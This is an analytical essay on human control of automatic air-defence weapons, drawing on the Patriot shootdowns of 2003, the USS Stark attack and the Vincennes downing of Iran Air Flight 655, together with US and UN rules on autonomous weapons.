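It is less clear that training would have prevented the first shootdown. Ding thinks even experienced operators could have done little, because Patriot's problems with friend-or-foe identification left them without the time or information to overrule the computer. Hawley is no longer sure what "adequately trained" means for this kind of job. The Army now teaches crews to question the system's classifications, but he reports similar incidents still occur in tests when events don't follow the script.

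### Confining automatic fire in advance

A crew can restrict automatic fire without switching it off. Mary Cummings, a roboticist and former Navy fighter pilot, argues in *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2019), an article for the magazine Technology and Society, that people have the most meaningful control when they decide beforehand which targets to attack and under what conditions. She is writing about offensive weapons, but a captain can restrict a defensive weapon in the same way. Not every system offers all the limits in this table, and a captain may have to impose some by order.

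| Limit | Automatic fire applies to | How the limit can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Target type | Contacts that the computer classes as missiles | The computer classes an aircraft as a missile |
| Speed | Contacts within a set range of speeds | A slow drone attacks |
| Sector | Contacts approaching within a chosen arc | The attack comes from another direction |
| Time | Contacts that appear during a set period | The attack comes later |

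The captain can set a minimum target speed for automatic fire. A helicopter might fly at 70 metres a second, an airliner at 250 and a subsonic missile at 300. If the minimum is 150, the weapon will spare the helicopter but not the airliner. Raising it to 280 spares both. At either setting, the crew must deal manually with a drone flying at 50 metres a second.

Combining limits on direction and time sharply reduces the danger to harmless aircraft. Suppose such aircraft approach a ship evenly from all directions and at all hours, and the captain allows automatic fire only within a 90-degree arc and for two hours a day. Only one harmless aircraft in 48 will then encounter a weapon that can fire automatically. If the captain can predict attacks well enough to choose an arc and hours that cover nine in ten of them, the ship keeps nine-tenths of the protection of automatic fire at about 2 per cent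 of the risk to harmless aircraft. If the captain is guessing and attacks are spread as evenly as harmless aircraft, the ship keeps only about 2 per cent of the protection.

Patriot offered its crews little of this flexibility. Hawley calls its automatic mode mostly "all-or-none", with few points where an operator could influence the computer's logic. Engineers had adapted it from Safeguard, an early-1970s system meant to shoot down nuclear missiles at the edge of space, but Patriot had to work much lower, in airspace full of aircraft. A limit on target type would not have prevented the second shootdown of 2003, because the batteries were in an automatic mode for use against ballistic missiles and radar interference had produced a false missile track.

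Commanders can also restrict fire by order. American air-defence doctrine has three standing levels. Under "weapons free", units may fire at anything they have not positively recognised as friendly. Under "weapons tight", they may fire only at what they have recognised as hostile, and under "weapons hold" only in self-defence or on a formal order. "Hold fire" is an emergency order to stop shooting at once and, if technically possible, to stop missiles already in flight from reaching their target. These orders don't change the weapon's settings, so a gun in automatic mode will keep firing unless someone at the console changes them.

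The exception for self-defence can defeat a "weapons hold" order. According to Hawley, the rules permitted the first Patriot shootdown as self-defence because the computer had classified the aircraft as a missile that homes in on radars. After the second shootdown, the Air Force, which had operational control of the batteries, withdrew the exception and required crews to get its permission for every shot. That would have protected friendly aircraft, but ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for a crew to get permission. Hawley says that the decision took Patriot out of the fight, and that luckily there were no more ballistic missiles to shoot down.

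In *Army of None* (2018), Scharre contrasts Patriot with Aegis. Aegis crews, as he describes them, write rules for particular threats and use automation to carry out the captain's intentions, whereas the Patriot crews of 2003 deferred to the machine. Hawley's account of the Army supports the claim about Patriot, but the claim about Aegis is harder to test. Captains reserve the automatic mode of Aegis for mortal danger, so it has had few chances to shoot down the wrong aircraft, while Patriot batteries ran in automatic mode during an invasion with friendly aircraft overhead. The good record of Aegis in automatic mode may owe as much to rare use as to careful rules. Those rules also could not protect the passengers of Flight 655, because a person ordered the shot that killed them.

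### Approval that shrinks to a brief veto

Bode and Watts argue that an operator may have the power to refuse a shot but no real chance to use it. They catalogued 28 air-defence systems and examined the operators' role in four that had brought down civilian or friendly aircraft. They found that as armed forces handed more tasks to machines, the operator's job changed from active control to passive supervision, a role they call "minimal but impossibly complex". When only seconds remain, even a system that requires formal approval gives the operator little more than a veto.

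Bode and Watts list three conditions for meaningful control. Operators must understand how the system selects targets, including its known weaknesses; know enough about what is happening around them; and be able to examine the machine's decision critically. Bode and Watts consider strict training necessary but "not a panacea", a view close to Hawley's later, more pessimistic position.

Their cases cannot show how often a brief veto fails, because they chose systems that had failed. But if their argument is right, adding a formal approval step will change little when the crew has only seconds. This fits the Patriot cases better than the Vincennes, whose captain had more than three minutes. His crew failed the second condition because they misread what the aircraft was doing.

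Bode and Watts also argue that decades of routine use have led governments to accept a smaller human role without ever openly deciding to. A recent change in American doctrine is consistent with this. In targeting principles it approved in April 2026, the Pentagon foresees "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", according to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report published by NDTV. Hawley says people are bad at monitoring. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions.

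An operator with little real control may still take the blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls this person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. The official inquiries partly support this idea. Ding counted over 70 references to the captain in the Navy's 153-page report on the Vincennes, and none to RCA, the company that developed Aegis. After the second Patriot shootdown, an Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer who had not stopped the engagement. Hawley thought this unjustified, because the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. But Montgomery observed that the authorities held no individual accountable in either case.

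Elish's idea predicts who will take the blame for an accident, not which crews will have one. But it is relevant to the number of deaths because, if investigators look no further than the person who pressed the button, the next crew will use the same display and could make the same mistake.

### Faults that begin with the contract

Ding traces these accidents to the way the Pentagon buys software. Under the usual "waterfall" method, officials write the requirements, a contractor designs and builds the system, and its future operators test it near the end. By then, changing the design is slow and expensive. Ding argues that this causes accidents in three ways. Designers produce confusing displays, miss dangers that an operator would have pointed out, and leave known faults in place because it is too late to fix them.

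The altitude display on Aegis is his example of the first. In the mid-1970s Matt Jaffe, an RCA engineer who had served on ships with forerunners of the system, argued for an indicator showing how fast an aircraft was climbing or descending. He argued until he was screaming at his boss, but he lost. Operators had to work out the change from successive altitude readings, in their heads or on paper. Jaffe recalls that the Navy reviewed the software requirements in a single meeting of a few hours. The Vincennes crew reported that the airliner was descending when the data from Aegis showed it climbing. The missing indicator might well have corrected that mistake, but the captain might still have fired.

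Patriot is stronger evidence for Ding, because the faults were known. Training exercises had shown that it performed poorly with IFF, and a Defense Science Board task force said in 2005 that it "remains puzzled" that nobody had fixed the problem. Testers had also found that the system could mistake aircraft for radar-homing missiles. According to Scharre, whom Ding quotes, nobody corrected this fault or taught operators about it. Anyone who had read those test results before the war could have predicted the kind of error that killed the first aircraft's crew.

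Another of Ding's cases concerns a captain who overrode a ship's automated steering system rather than a weapon. In August 2017 the destroyer USS John S. McCain turned into the path of an oil tanker near Singapore, and ten sailors died. The captain had switched the steering system to backup mode, which removed built-in safeguards. He had got used to running it that way partly because he could not make sense of some of its automated functions during sea trials. The Navy's specialists in designing equipment for human users had played no part in modernising the system. A clearer system might have helped him understand it well enough to leave the safeguards on.

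However, the theory could explain a danger across a whole fleet, but not why one ship fired and others did not. The same purchasing method produced every Aegis cruiser and every Patriot battery, and most of them never shot down a friendly or civilian aircraft. Ding's only contrasting case is a flight-planning program that an Air Force software team developed with constant advice from its users. The program had trouble handling 2,627 flights during the evacuation of Kabul in 2021, and the team fixed the problems within 12 hours. Ding cautions that this was one mission and that a failure would have had different consequences from those in his other cases.

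The Pentagon is trying something like his remedy. In a memorandum of 30 September, it told a new office for autonomous systems to test a purchasing process that connects operators, developers and manufacturers, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *Pentagon Seeks To Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* (2026). The process also stresses rapid fielding, which could leave less time to find faults.

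### Proving that a weapon beats a person

Cummings would rather test the finished weapon than rely on a person to catch its mistakes at the last second. She proposes that an autonomous weapon enter service only after rigorous tests show that it identifies targets, responds to unexpected events and follows the rules of engagement better than people do in similar circumstances. She would also end American manufacturers' legal protection against claims for battlefield accidents.

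She doubts the human safeguard because people fail even without automation. In April 1994, two American F-15 fighters shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people aboard. The pilots had mistaken them for Iraqi helicopters. Someone on a radar aircraft had cleared the Black Hawks to enter the zone, but the controller on the same aircraft who was talking to the fighters did not know this. One investigation found 130 human errors. Requiring a person to approve every shot would not have saved anyone, because people had approved both shots.

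Certification is difficult because the errors that matter are rare. If a weapon fires at none of the harmless contacts it meets in tests, testers can be 95 per cent confident that its true error rate is below about three divided by the number of contacts. To show that it wrongly shoots at fewer than one harmless aircraft in 10,000, they would need about 30,000 encounters without a mistake, with as much variety as real traffic. Past tests have been much less demanding. Congressional auditors reported in 1988 that crews testing weapons such as Aegis could work out the general direction, timing and type of the attacks in advance. Cummings concedes that engineers do not yet know how to test whether systems that learn from data can handle situations nobody foresaw. Phalanx, which applies fixed rules to a contact's motion, should be easier to certify.

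Certification might have saved the first aircraft that Patriot shot down. Testers had already found the fault, so an independent body with the power to refuse approval could have barred automatic fire at targets classified as radar-homing missiles until engineers fixed it. Certification would have helped less on the Vincennes. The ship's Aegis system supplied accurate altitude data and might have passed an equipment test, so certifiers would also have had to test the crew and their displays.

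### What the rules require

The main American rule is the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, on autonomy in weapon systems. According to an Associated Press report in Broadband Breakfast's *Trump Calls for Military to Accelerate Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the 2023 version requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It also requires realistic testing and clear procedures for trained operators to activate and deactivate a system's functions, which comes close to requiring an off switch. The directive requires a special senior review for autonomous weapons, but exempts operator-supervised systems that defend crewed ships and bases against sudden or mass attacks.

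This text may already be out of date. In June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. A Senate defence bill would also put some of the directive's testing requirements into law, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. The bill would forbid using AI to plan attacks without appropriate human judgement, but does not define that judgement.

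No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons. *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (News, 2026) explains that existing humanitarian law still applies to them, including the duties to distinguish civilians from combatants and to take feasible precautions. The law also requires attackers to call off an attack once it becomes apparent that the target is civilian, so they need some way to stop the weapon, but the law does not specify a switch.

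The United Nations is discussing a more explicit requirement. In April 2026 the chair of an expert group circulated a text that would require states to ensure that autonomous weapons "can be deactivated in a timely manner" and to confine them to "a defined perimeter". Elliot Winter, a lecturer in international law, quotes the text in JURIST's *Autonomous Weapons Are Outrunning the Law That Governs Them* and objects that it does not settle how far an operator should be able to intervene during an attack. He favours direct human control throughout. Applied to air defence, his proposal would rule out automatic mode even against a missile that leaves no time for a decision.

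The expert group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September, its chair told a UN preparatory committee. In November, the Review Conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons gave the experts two more years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). About 100 countries had wanted binding rules soon. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, the Greek outlet InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026) reports, and the convention's 128 parties decide by consensus.

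The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the outcome. It wants a binding ban on autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people directly, and restrictions on all others, presumably including guns that shoot at missiles. Its president and the UN secretary-general had jointly called for effective human supervision and for "timely intervention and deactivation".

The 2023 directive requires a way to deactivate the weapon's functions, and the April text would place a similar requirement on other countries that adopted it. Neither these texts nor the Red Cross's demands require evidence that deactivation saves lives. A navy could comply with a control that works perfectly in every test, even if its crews always reached it too late in a real attack.

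## Would automatic fire have saved the USS Stark?

Two missiles killed 37 sailors aboard the USS Stark on 17 May 1987. The frigate's Phalanx gun was not in automatic mode when the attack began, so nobody switched automatic fire off during the attack. Commentators nevertheless often treat the case as one in which an officer did so and the crew died as a result. It is uncertain whether automatic fire would have stopped both missiles.

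Much of the evidence comes from Rear Admiral Grant Sharp, who questioned the crew in Bahrain and reported to his superiors on 12 June. Newspapers quoted some of his conclusions that autumn, but the copy that the U.S. Navy (2018) released under the Freedom of Information Act omits his opinions and many technical findings. A 1988 analysis in *Proceedings*, the magazine of the U.S. Naval Institute, fills some of the gaps.

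### From radar contact to impact

Iraq had been at war with Iran since 1980. According to *Proceedings*, Iraqi pilots had flown 330 missions against shipping in the Persian Gulf in nine months and hit 40 ships, but had never attacked an American warship. The Stark was patrolling international waters in the central Gulf when, at about 20:00, an American radar aircraft reported an Iraqi Mirage F-1 fighter heading towards the ship. At 20:15 Captain Glenn Brindel stopped at the combat information centre, the room from which the crew ran the ship's sensors and weapons. He told Lieutenant Basil Moncrief, the tactical action officer in charge there, to watch the jet closely.

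At 20:50 the Phalanx operator left for the toilet. A senior technician had given him permission, but neither of them told Moncrief, and the operator's seat was still empty when the missiles hit. Brindel went to his cabin at 20:57. A minute later the ship's own radar picked up the Mirage, 70 nautical miles away. (All miles in this account are nautical.)

At 21:02 Moncrief heard that the Mirage would pass within four miles of the ship. In the same minute, *Proceedings* reports, the jet's radar locked on to the Stark for several seconds, meaning that it stopped scanning and tracked only the ship. A pilot may do this before firing, though Iraqi and Iranian pilots had also done it to American ships they did not attack. At 21:03, with the jet 43 miles away, a radar operator asked permission to send the standard radio warning. Moncrief answered, "No, wait." At 21:05 the jet turned towards the ship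 from 32.5 miles away, and nobody in the room noticed.

The pilot launched his first Exocet missile at 21:07, from 22.5 miles. A lookout saw a bright light on the horizon and reported it as a vessel. Moncrief then noticed that the jet had turned and told an ensign to call the captain, who didn't answer in his cabin or on the bridge. He also told the ensign to take over the weapons control console, but the ship's second-in-command was sitting there and had to get up first.

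At 21:08 the pilot fired again, from 15.5 miles away according to Navy Matters' *USS Stark Lessons* (2025), an anonymous blog post that draws mainly on *Missile Inbound*, a 1997 book about the attack. At about the same time, the Stark's crew sent their first radio warning, then a second. The Mirage's radar seemed to lock on again. A sailor ran to arm the chaff launchers, which throw out clouds of reflective material to confuse a missile's radar. Arming them took about 45 seconds.

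At 21:09 the lookout called "missile inbound" over a telephone circuit. The sailor taking calls in the combat information centre heard him, but nobody told Moncrief. The first missile hit the port side without exploding. The second hit 20 to 30 seconds later and exploded just inside the hull. The crew had fired no weapons or decoys.

Early Pentagon statements put the launches at 11 or 12 miles, but the longer ranges of 22.5 and 15.5 miles fit better with the findings of a joint American and Iraqi inquiry. The Los Angeles Times' *Iraq Claims Stark Violated War Zone, Pentagon Says* (1987) describes those findings: the pilot fired the missiles 70 seconds apart, but they hit 25 seconds apart. If he had fired both from about 12 miles, the hits would also have come about 70 seconds apart. At 300 metres a second, a missile takes 139 seconds to travel 22.5 miles and 96 seconds to travel 15.5 miles.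 Launches 70 seconds apart would then produce hits 27 seconds apart, within two seconds of the inquiry's figure.

### Off, manual or standby

Three days after the attack, Brindel said in the Los Angeles Times' *No Time to Fire, U.S. Skipper Says* that the crew normally kept Phalanx in manual mode because in automatic it might shoot at low-flying aircraft that were not hostile. He said they were switching it to automatic when the first missile hit.

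Sharp found that the gun had not even been switched to manual. The U.S. Navy report says it was in standby "during the entire attack". *Proceedings* describes it as "turned off" in one passage, but says in others that Moncrief put it in standby at about 21:08. If he did, the gun had been off until roughly a minute before impact.

Sharp's version deserves the most trust because he cross-examined the people involved under formal rules. Brindel was unreliable on at least one other point, since he told reporters he had been in the command centre during the attack, while the investigators placed him in his cabin. The times in *Proceedings* still conflict with Sharp's finding. But on either account, the gun could not fire in the last minute, and this was not because anyone had taken it out of automatic mode.

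This may have been normal practice. A Navy spokesman said that a ship at the Stark's level of alert had a third of its crew manning the weapons but would typically not have them "energised", according to a newspaper report in the New Zealand archive Papers Past. An energised Phalanx could fire within five seconds.

A week after the attack, the military writer Harry Summers (1987) defended Brindel's policy in *Stark Tragedy*, arguing that Brindel would have been "derelict" to choose automatic mode because friendly aircraft were common in the Gulf. Iraqi and Iranian jets had locked their radars on to American ships many times, and all had turned away when warned. In an interview quoted by *Time*, Brindel recalled that an American warship had nearly shot down an Iranian airliner full of pilgrims in about 1985. He said the Navy had drilled the incident into every commander in the Gulf as a reason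 for restraint.

The airliner is a better argument for caution with long-range missiles than with Phalanx, whose rounds are effective to less than a mile. Phalanx can't reach an airliner at cruising height or a fighter that passes four miles away, as Moncrief expected the Mirage to do. Navy Matters makes a similar objection. Automatic fire mainly endangered aircraft that flew low and close to the ship, such as helicopters. Phalanx later hit friendly aircraft by accident, so Brindel was right to see some danger.

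He might have reduced that danger and kept automatic fire by adjusting the gun's speed limits, as an industry source suggested in the Los Angeles Times' *Stark's Missile System May Have Been Malfunctioning*. The Mirage covered seven miles in 70 seconds between its two launches, or about 185 metres a second. With a minimum of 250 metres a second, the gun would not have fired even at this attacking jet at that speed, but it could still have fired at the missiles. Pentagon officials refused to discuss whether the Stark's gun could have been programmed that way.

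### An alarm that sounded too often

The crew had also lost a warning through a decision unrelated to firing. The ship's SLQ-32 receiver detected radar signals from aircraft and missiles and compared them with a library of known types. It could identify a signal's type and direction but not the distance to its source. When it recognised a missile, it was supposed to show a symbol on the screen and sound an alarm, but the main operator had turned off the sound. According to *Proceedings*, he later explained that the alarm went off too easily and distracted him from analysing other signals.

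This is a clear case of disuse. The operator could do the rest of his job with less distraction, but he had to watch the screen for a threat that might appear for only a few seconds. *Proceedings* suggests that he might have looked away while answering Moncrief.

It is harder to say whether silencing the alarm led to any deaths. Neither of the two SLQ-32 operators saw a missile warning, and specialists told *Proceedings* that the symbol was extremely hard to mistake. The SLQ-32's library may have contained faulty or outdated information about the Exocet, a problem the Navy admitted. *Surface Forces Are Ready*, another U.S. Naval Institute article, mentions authoritative reports that the receiver did not detect the missile. If it didn't, the alarm would not have sounded even with its sound on.

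The blog Navy Matters has a different explanation. It argues that the brief signal at 21:08, which the crew thought came from the Mirage, probably came from the first missile's own radar, and that anyone who recognised this would have had time to select automatic mode. It offers no recording or test to support this. If the blog is right, the receiver did detect the missile, but either it classified the signal wrongly or the operators overlooked its warning. An audible alarm would have helped only in the second case.

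### Four conditions for stopping both missiles

If Brindel had left Phalanx in automatic mode all evening, the missing operator and the silent alarm would have mattered much less, because the gun would have searched for the missiles and fired by itself. The times below are calculated from the launch ranges and the gun's usual detection and firing distances, assuming that both missiles flew at 300 metres a second.

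| Event | First missile | Second missile |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot launches | 139 seconds before the first hit | 69 seconds before |
| Phalanx could detect it, at 10 miles | 62 seconds before | 35 seconds before |
| Phalanx could lock on, at 5 miles | 31 seconds before | 4 seconds before |
| Phalanx could open fire, at 2 miles | 12 seconds before | 15 seconds after |
| Missile hits if nothing stops it | 0 | 27 seconds after |

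This schedule leaves time to shoot at both missiles, one after the other. But the gun also had to be working, detect each missile, have a clear shot at it and hit it.

When the Stark left port that morning, its Phalanx had been intermittently failing one of its operating tests. Technicians later traced the problem to a badly connected wire in the circuit that measured the gun's elevation. Brindel knew of the failures but did not report them to his superiors. His combat systems officer had told him that the gun still worked in "battle short", a combat setting that bypasses protective shutdowns, and a replacement part was on order.

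Sharp also found that the crew had not fired the gun for calibration or training since 22 March, eight weeks before the attack, and that the calibration was overdue. Some of the crew wrongly believed they could fire it only in designated gunnery areas.

Even a small elevation error could make the gun miss. At 1,490 metres, the limit of its effective range, an error of a tenth of a degree moves the burst by 2.6 metres, and an Exocet is only about 35 centimetres across. Phalanx corrects its aim as it fires, so it might have recovered, but the correction would have taken up part of the few seconds when the gun is most effective.

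None of this proves that the gun would have failed. The *Proceedings* analysis found no evidence that it was out of action. An unnamed source told the *Los Angeles Times* that the gun would have worked "if they had flipped the switch to automatic", but doubted that it was fully functional in every mode.

The radar on the Stark's Phalanx gun may not have detected the missiles. The Los Angeles Times' *Frigate Reportedly Failed Exocet Test* describes an exercise near Puerto Rico that same month, in which a frigate of the Stark's class faced drones imitating Exocets. Anonymous officials said the frigate failed several times to detect the drones and defend itself with complete success. One said that only the Phalanx radar missed the drones and that the ship's other radars tracked them. If that is accurate, a Phalanx could fail to detect a target even when the crew expected an attack, and automatic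 mode could not have helped.

The attack on the Stark did not directly test whether Phalanx could detect the missiles. Unnamed officials told the Los Angeles Times that Phalanx should have sounded an alarm even in manual mode, and took its silence as a possible sign of a fault. That inference depended on Brindel's claim that the gun was in manual. If Sharp is right that it was in standby, the silence is much weaker evidence of a fault. However, *Proceedings* states that Phalanx searches for targets even in standby, and that there was no indication it had found any.

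The ship's heading may also have kept Phalanx from engaging the missiles. The Stark was steering 300 degrees and the missiles came from 270, so they approached 30 degrees to the left of the bow. Phalanx sits near the stern on ships of this class, and the structure in front blocks part of its view. According to *Proceedings*, the missiles were near the edge of the arc in which the gun could engage them, and may have flown along the edge of its blind zone. When Moncrief ordered one of the ship's fire-control radars to track the Mirage, a technician told him that the jet was in that radar's blind zone.

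A turn of 60 degrees to the right would have put the missiles directly off the port side. At an assumed rate of two degrees a second, the turn would have taken half a minute, so the crew had time to complete it after the first launch. But somebody had to order it, because automatic mode controls the gun, not the rudder. Sharp found that the Stark held its course from the moment its radar detected the jet until the second missile hit.

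Finally, the gun had to hit both missiles. If it missed the first, it would still have had 15 seconds before the second came within firing distance. But Brindel said that the first impact knocked out the ship's electronics, which would have ended the ship's defence. The U.S. Navy report casts some doubt on his claim, since the ship kept electrical power throughout and the room for controlling Phalanx locally escaped damage.

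Stopping just one missile might have saved some of the crew, but the sources disagree about which one killed more people. *Proceedings* attributes the casualties to the second, which exploded. Sharp judged that the first did more damage even though its warhead failed, because it carried burning propellant deeper into the ship. Each missile brought about 300 pounds of propellant into the sleeping quarters. Three of the dead were in the chief petty officers' quarters and appeared to have been killed by the heat or flame of the first missile.

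Several modest doubts can add up to a large one. Suppose, using invented figures, that there was an 80 per cent chance that the gun worked, the same chance that its radar could detect the missiles, and the same chance that it had a clear line of fire. Suppose also that it had an 80 per cent chance of destroying each missile it fired at, regardless of what happened to the other. The gun would then have had a 33 per cent chance of stopping both missiles, a 16 per cent chance of stopping only one, and a 51 per cent chance of stopping neither. The chance of stopping neither is high because both missiles would have got through if the gun was faulty, its radar could not detect them, or its line of fire was blocked.

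Raising each of the four chances to 95 per cent makes the chance of stopping both missiles 77 per cent. Someone that confident in the gun could reasonably think automatic mode would probably have saved the ship, but the evidence from the exercise and the ship's heading makes such confidence hard to justify. Still, even a one-in-three chance of preventing 37 deaths is very valuable, and the gun had no chance of preventing them in standby.

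### What the crew could have done by hand

Sharp concluded more firmly that the ship's combat system, "if properly employed", could have defended it without its having to "absorb the first hit", as reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Navy Panel Stresses Safety After Stark Attack*. But he was assessing the whole combat system. The crew had also left unused a 76-millimetre gun, machine guns, chaff and long-range missiles that could have reached the Mirage. According to *Proceedings*, chaff might have worked even if the crew had fired it very late. So Sharp's conclusion does not mean that Phalanx in automatic mode would have been enough.

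Brindel disputed the Navy's account in a letter reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Stark’s Skipper Blames Faulty Radar*. He admitted "deficiencies in the watch" but wrote that the ship's radars and electronics "did not function as advertised". Each side had an interest in its version, since Brindel's career was at stake and the Navy had dozens of ships with similar equipment. He may be right that the radar missed the missiles, because a lookout saw them and no radar operator is known to have. But faulty equipment does not explain why Moncrief refused to warn a jet that his crew had on radar, or why nobody noticed the jet turn towards the ship.

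The *Proceedings* analysis argues that Moncrief should have radioed the Mirage at 21:03, when the operator first asked, and that when the Mirage turned at 21:05, he should have put Phalanx in automatic, locked a fire-control radar on to the jet and changed course. It argues that the pilot could not have ignored that radar, though he might have ignored a radio call.

This plan needs automatic fire for only about four minutes, from the aircraft's turn toward the ship until the missiles hit. A friendly helicopter would have been at risk only if it had flown close to the ship during that time. The plan also has the crew change the ship's course, which automatic mode could not do. It meets most of Brindel's objection to automatic fire, if somebody notices the aircraft's turn.

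Nobody switched the Stark's gun to automatic, and this is the best argument for leaving it in that mode from the start. The Los Angeles Times' *The Stark Was the Right Ship for the Job* observes that neither a crew nor its equipment can stay on alert continuously. The blog Navy Matters would make automatic the normal setting in any war zone. Crews would leave it only when an aircraft they had verified as friendly received permission to approach. The blog accepts that this would occasionally kill a friendly pilot, and would blame the pilot for carelessness. Such blame is too harsh if the pilot's radio has failed, and the proposal assumes that these deaths would be rare.

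Manual mode would have been a weaker safeguard than automatic that night. If the gun had detected the first missile and sounded an alarm, a person would have had about a minute to fire the gun. But the Phalanx operator was away, and the remaining fire-control technician was busy with the jet. He locked a radar on to the jet at 21:09, when it was about ten miles away and both missiles were already in flight. With a trained person at the console, manual mode could have protected the ship from these two missiles almost as well as automatic.

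An earlier radio warning might not have changed the outcome either. The Iraqi pilot claimed he never heard the two calls the Stark made, although his superiors said he understood English and was monitoring the international channels. According to the joint inquiry described in the Los Angeles Times, he relied on his radar in the dark and thought his target was inside the zone Iran had declared closed, and was therefore Iranian or helping Iran. But a call at 21:03 would have given the crew four more minutes before he fired to notice that he was not answering.

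The destroyer USS Coontz had faced a similar approach three days earlier. According to *Proceedings*, when an Iraqi Mirage came within 39 miles, the crew radioed the pilot to ask for identification. While they waited for an answer, they turned the ship broadside to give its weapons a clear line of fire, put a missile on the launcher and armed the chaff. The pilot never turned towards the ship.

The Coontz crew started these preparations when the jet was about as close to them as the Mirage was to the Stark when Moncrief said "No, wait." They did not use automatic fire, and they harmed no one. Their ship might have had a better chance than the Stark of surviving an attack, but the pilot did not attack, so nobody knows. There is also no sign that the preparations deterred him, since he may never have meant to fire. But the crew showed that it was possible, in the same waters and the same week,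 to get ready in time and still hold fire.

### INS Hanit and USS Gravely

In July 2006 a missile fired by Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed group, hit the Israeli corvette INS Hanit off Beirut and killed four sailors. The ship's missile defences were reportedly off, partly because friendly aircraft were operating nearby. This was Brindel's reason too, but it was stronger off Beirut, where Israel was flying combat missions close to its own ships. As with the Stark, the attack doesn't show whether the defences would have detected and hit the missile if they had been on.

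In January 2024 the Phalanx gun on the destroyer USS Gravely destroyed a missile at close range over the Red Sea, fired by Houthi forces in Yemen. This shows that the gun can stop a real missile in combat, at least in its modern form and with a crew that expected attacks. The interception would support automatic fire only if the gun was in automatic mode and an operator would have been too slow, and it is not clear that either was true.

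## Did human judgement or the machine bring down Iran Air Flight 655?

The Stark's crew never fired at the missiles that hit their ship. Less than fourteen months later, in the same gulf, the crew of the cruiser USS Vincennes fired at an airliner climbing from its airport on a scheduled flight. Some writers think the crew trusted their computer too much, which would make the case a warning against automated weapons. Others think the crew paid it too little attention. In that case, the machine had better information than the captain acted on, and automatic fire might have spared the 290 people on board.

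Most of the evidence comes from the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty. His team had the ship's data tapes, which recorded second by second what the radar measured and which buttons most operators pressed, but not what the captain and his closest advisers did at their consoles. In a 2009 talk at the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, Reuben Pitts, who led the analysis of the tapes, tried to correct errors he saw in later accounts.

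### Seven minutes over the strait

On the morning of 3 July, Iranian gunboats fired on a helicopter from the Vincennes. Captain Will Rogers took the ship towards them at high speed and opened fire at 10:13. It was the crew's first combat, and during it the ship entered Iranian waters. Four minutes later Flight 655 took off for Dubai, 27 minutes late, from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that airliners shared with fighters. Iran had moved at least one F-14 there in late June, and American intelligence had warned of an attack over the 4 July weekend. (Times here are Iranian, and miles are nautical.)

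| Time | Distance from ship | Recorded altitude | Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:17 | 47 miles | 900 feet | Radar detects the airliner; an operator labels it "unknown, assumed enemy" |
| 10:19 | 40 miles | 4,000 feet | The crew send their first radio warning |
| 10:20 | 34 miles | 6,160 feet | An operator reports a military IFF reply; the label "F-14" follows |
| 10:21 | 28 miles | about 7,000 feet | Rogers tells his superior that he will fire at 20 miles unless it turns away |
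| 10:22 | 20 miles | about 10,000 feet | Rogers withholds fire |
| 10:23 | 16 miles | 11,230 feet | Warnings continue; reports of a descent begin late in this minute |
| 10:24:05 | about 11.5 miles | about 12,400 feet | Rogers turns the firing key |
| 10:24:22 | 10 miles | 12,950 feet | The first of two missiles leaves the ship |
| 10:24:43 | 8 miles | 13,500 feet | It hits the airliner |

Rogers focused on the gunboats for most of this time. At 10:20 a round jammed in one of the ship's two large guns, and an officer ordered full rudder at 30 knots to keep the other gun pointed at the boats. Books and loose equipment fell off the consoles in the command centre. Rogers relied on an adviser beside him to tell him what was happening in the air.

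The crew sent warnings on a military distress frequency and a civilian one. Nobody on the airliner answered, and Rogers took the silence as evidence that it was hostile. This was weak evidence, because Fogarty found that such warnings didn't make clear which aircraft the ship was addressing. He also thought the pilots were probably too busy after take-off to monitor the distress frequency. American ships in the gulf each had only one civilian-band radio, which could take an hour to retune, so the crew couldn't readily call air traffic control. Obeying a warning could also be dangerous. On 8 June a British Airways crew turned as an American warship instructed and nearly collided with another airliner.

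### How an airliner became an F-14

The computer did not identify the airliner as a fighter. An operator labelled it "unknown, assumed enemy" because a standing order required that label for every contact from Iran. General George Crist, who headed US Central Command and reviewed Fogarty's findings, later had the order corrected.

The more specific label came from an IFF reading. A transponder can reply in several modes. Only military aircraft use Mode II, while both civilian and military aircraft use Mode III. About three minutes after take-off, the ship's identification supervisor saw a Mode II reply with the code 1100, which American intelligence associated with Iranian F-14s. He announced a possible F-14 on an internal circuit, and another operator attached an F-14 tag to the contact on the large screens.

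Flight 655 sent only Mode III, code 6760, from take-off until the missile hit, and Airbus had never delivered an airliner with Mode II equipment. The Mode II reply probably came from another aircraft. The supervisor's equipment accepted replies only from a limited band of distances, called a range gate. When he selected the airliner on his screen, he placed the gate over Bandar Abbas, where the airliner then was. The selection symbol moved with the aircraft, but the gate had to be moved by hand, and he left it in place for almost 90 seconds. An aircraft at 300 knots covers seven and a half miles in that time, so he was soon reading replies from the airfield while looking at a symbol well out over the water.

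That morning, layers of air near the sea surface trapped radio waves and carried them much further than usual, so a reply from an aircraft on the ground could reach a ship that would normally be too far away. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War* gives an F-14 parked at Bandar Abbas as the most likely source of the reply. Fogarty was less specific, because a C-130 transport or an F-4 fighter could have sent the same kind of reply.

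The ship's central computer checked IFF separately, matching each reply to a particular contact, and never recorded a Mode II reply from the airliner. But at least three other operators remembered seeing one on their own equipment. Several also remembered hearing a report of an F-14 from the ship's signals-intelligence room, though the man on duty there denied making one.

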